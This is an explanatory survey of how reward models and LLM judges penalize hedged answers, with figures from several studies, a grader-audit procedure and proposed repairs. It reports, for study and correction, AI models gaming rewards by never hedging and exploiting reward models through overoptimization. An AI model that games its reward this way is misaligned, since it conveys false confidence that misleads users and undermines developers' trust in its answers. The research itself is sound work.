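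Both corrections also beat ordinary training for Mistral-7B on all six datasets under the same conditions, and they had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary training, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. But calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.37 are still very large, discrimination hardly changed, and most of the gain came from stating lower confidence overall.

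The formulas help explain this, because neither method gives a model a reason to state an intermediate confidence such as 70%. The PPO-C reward simplifies to a + 2s(r − a), where s is the stated confidence, r is the answer's score, and a is the average score. A model that expects an above-average score should therefore state 100%, and one that expects a below-average score should state 0%. In PPO-M, if raters would choose an answer with probability q, the ideal reward gap between its high- and low-confidence copies is ln(q/(1 − q)), so the high-confidence copy gets a higher reward whenever q is above one half.

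Both methods also depend on human preference rather than correctness. The chosen answer in a pair may be wrong, and the rejected one may be right but badly written. Where outcomes are known, computing the reward from them avoids both problems.

### Correct answers with cautious wording

The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then leading a major leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. When only the right answer had this phrase, the reward models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. A model trained on such rewards gets a lower reward for hedging whether it is right or wrong,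 so it maximizes its reward by never hedging, however unsure it is.

Three of the five came from a family whose developers were unusually careful with their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that verified preference data and clear rules for annotators improved results on every benchmark it used. High scores on general benchmarks evidently do not show that a reward model treats honest uncertainty fairly.

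Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, and these can make the same mistake even when given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added common phrases of certainty or doubt to answers that people had already marked right or wrong, and human annotators checked the edited versions. In one test, the judge marked a single reply against a reference answer. In another, it chose between a right reply and a wrong one, and the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. The first two columns of figures cover 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

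| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Same answers, cautious | Right reply chosen, both plain | Right reply chosen, only it cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

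Adding cautious phrases to a model's replies can reverse its ranking against another model. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when both wrote plainly, but 22.8% after the researchers added cautious phrases to its replies. Some of these phrases were strong, though. One reply began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might reasonably have read as a refusal to commit.

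These judges are now old, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the best current models would lower their scores for doubt. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of hiring, found the same bias in other models. Every model tested scored hedged interview answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.610 for hedged answers and 3.276 for confident ones. Three methods for reducing the bias helped some models, while others kept their bias or became more biased.

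### How people respond to uncertain advice

People do not seem to have the same difficulty when they can check the answer. In the study of language-model judges, human judges with a reference answer correctly marked 87.3% of plain replies and 87.0% of cautious ones, though the sample was small, with 100 replies in each group. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers had no reference answer, and people plausibly rely on tone when checking is hard.

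People who dislike hesitant advisers do not necessarily dislike uncertain advice. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), 4,806 participants across 11 studies forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. They rated confident advisers above advisers who were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing directly between advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. However, participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

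The same researchers found similar results in later work. In all but one of the relevant studies in Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were at least somewhat more likely to adopt an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser included a confidence interval.

For AI models, this suggests that "70% likely to be Canberra" may lose much less approval than "I'm not sure, but maybe Canberra", although both express doubt. The experiments used human advisers, so a developer should test this on raters before relying on it.

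#### Trust and accuracy

Users can also trust an answer more than its accuracy justifies because nothing in it signals doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people played a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent, deciding each time whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or stated its answer plainly, and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. They evidently took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

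The lack of a hedge is weak evidence that a current model's answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (a discrimination of 0.56).

In a second part of the trivia game, players learned after each round whether the agent had been right. When the agent's wording matched its accuracy, they made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confidently wrong answers among the first 20 questions and averaged 86% on the well-calibrated rounds, while a group that saw five *underconfident* answers recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference suggests that early overconfidence does more lasting damage to users' judgment than early underconfidence.

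### Rain forecasts that were too high

An audience can also push forecasts towards caution. A broadcaster might reasonably expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about an unexpectedly dry day, and so overstate small chances of rain. People often cite The Weather Channel as an example, based on figures in Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008).

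"Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts" compared 14 months of the company's forecasts for 42 US locations with what happened. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. It made 4,930 such forecasts, so chance cannot explain the gap. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

However, Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias came from the forecasters' editing tool, and do not attribute it to complaints. Forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the probability to fit. The software counted any probability up to 29% as a dry forecast and seemed to treat all such probabilities as nearly equivalent.

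The example is therefore weak evidence that audiences distort forecasts, though it shows how a bias can enter after a forecaster makes a judgment and before the number is published. Similarly, an AI model's overconfidence after training may come from the raters, the reward model or the training algorithm, and new rating instructions will fix only the part that comes from the raters.

### Auditing a grader

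A developer can test a reward model or judge directly by changing the stated confidence and keeping everything else the same:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and write one right and one plausible wrong answer to each.
2. Make several copies of each answer that differ only in stated confidence, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Add a plain copy and some with verbal hedges.
3. Add a neutral phrase of similar length to another copy, because some graders react to length.
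4. Grade every copy. If the grader compares pairs, run each pair in both orders.
5. Average the effect of higher confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and resample whole questions to estimate the margin of error.

| Effect of higher confidence on right answers | Effect on wrong answers | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reward | Lower reward | The right direction |
| Higher reward | Higher reward | Bias towards confidence |
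| Lower reward | Lower reward | Bias towards caution |
| None | None | The grader ignores confidence |

Fein and colleagues set out a similar standard for hedging. The grader should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. It can meet this standard only on questions it can answer itself, so the developer should also report results separately for questions on which the grader picks the right answer when neither answer is hedged.

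A grader can pass the test of direction and still teach overconfidence. Suppose that raising the stated confidence from 30% to 90% adds 0.9 to the reward for a right answer and takes 0.3 from the reward for a wrong one. A model with belief q in its answer gains from claiming 90% whenever

0.9q > 0.3(1 − q),

which is whenever q is above 25%. With the Brier score as the reward, the same change adds 0.48 to a right answer and takes 0.72 from a wrong one, so it pays only when q is above 60%, halfway between the two reports. The sizes of the two effects therefore matter as much as their signs. With rewards for several confidence levels, the developer can calculate which report would earn the most at each belief and compare it with the belief itself.

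### Repairing the ratings and the reward model

The simplest fix is to help raters judge correctness without relying on tone. They can score correctness and wording separately, with a reference answer or enough time to look one up. Their instructions should include examples in which a cautious right answer is rated above a confident wrong one, and should say that a hedge is a fault only if the evidence justifies more confidence.

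Raters also need a way to express doubt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge", tracking how often raters use them, and not penalizing raters who do. Frequent use may reveal an ambiguous question or an unclear instruction. The paper also warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that raters may interpret a word such as "honest" differently.

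To correct the data, developers can count hedges in chosen and rejected answers and add pairs that differ only in confidence. When the correct answer is known, they should use it to label these pairs instead of the raters' original choice. *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests training annotators and adding more varied expressions of uncertainty, but warns that swapping labels in existing data could introduce new biases.

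Researchers can also change a reward model after it has been trained. Fein and colleagues compared each model's internal activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged the differences, and removed that component before calculating the reward. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%.

Correcting too strongly can remove useful information. In a test with answers labelled low, medium or high confidence, the same method raised the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength version left it unchanged. Developers therefore need to tune the correction for each reward model.

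They should also repeat the audit for other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. Fein and colleagues found that some developers had overcorrected when they tried to remove a preference for long answers. Several newer reward models penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

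#### Keeping vague wording from earning rewards

The grader should reward answers for how closely the doubt they express matches how often such answers are wrong. A bonus for every hedge would replace overconfidence with needless hedging, because a model could add "I may be wrong" to everything.

One way to score the confidence an answer conveys is to turn its wording into a number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) asks a language model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much confidence a sentence conveys, judging by the wording alone. The prompt includes phrases that people have already rated. If readers take "I think" to mean 60%, the developer can apply the Brier score to 0.6. A model that conveys 50% on every answer then always scores 0.25. Whenever its real confidence differs from 50%, conveying that confidence would, by the model's own estimate, give a better score on average.

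The number assigned to a confidence phrase should reflect how readers understand the phrase, not how often the model is right when using it. Otherwise a model that uses "certainly" when it is right 60% of the time would look perfectly calibrated while misleading its users. Abstentions need a separate grade, because a response like "the document doesn't say" can be firm without answering the question. Answers must also be specific enough to mark right or wrong, or the model could raise its score by naming a continent instead of a city.

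### Disagreement among reward models

Some developers use several reward models and lower the reward when those models disagree. This guards against a different problem, in which the model being trained can produce unusual outputs that one reward model overrates by mistake but others may not. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* reports better results on dialogue and summarization from a method that accounts for uncertainty in the reward.

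Penalizing answers that graders disagree on does not in itself penalize a model's honest doubt, because the disagreement reflects the graders' uncertainty rather than the model's. A model can be only 60% sure of an answer that every grader scores the same, or entirely sure of one they score differently.

Lowering an answer's reward when graders disagree can penalize honest uncertainty if they disagree about hedging. Suppose three reward models give a direct answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an honest, hedged answer 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0. The hedged answer has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0. But if the developer subtracts the standard deviation, the hedged answer scores 1.55 and the direct answer 1.92. The same could happen when human ratings differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes giving less weight to rewards on which annotations vary, so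 a cautious answer that divides raters could lose part of its reward.

Reward models can agree with each other and still score hedged answers unfairly. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges cannot remove an error they share. If every reward model marks down hedging by the same amount, their disagreement will be small, and a penalty based on that disagreement will not reflect the bias.

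To detect the first problem, the developer can also record during the audit how much the graders disagree about each copy of an answer. If they disagree more about cautious copies than about confident ones with the same content, the penalty is discouraging doubt. The developer can then remove the stated confidence before measuring disagreement, and score the confidence separately against known outcomes.
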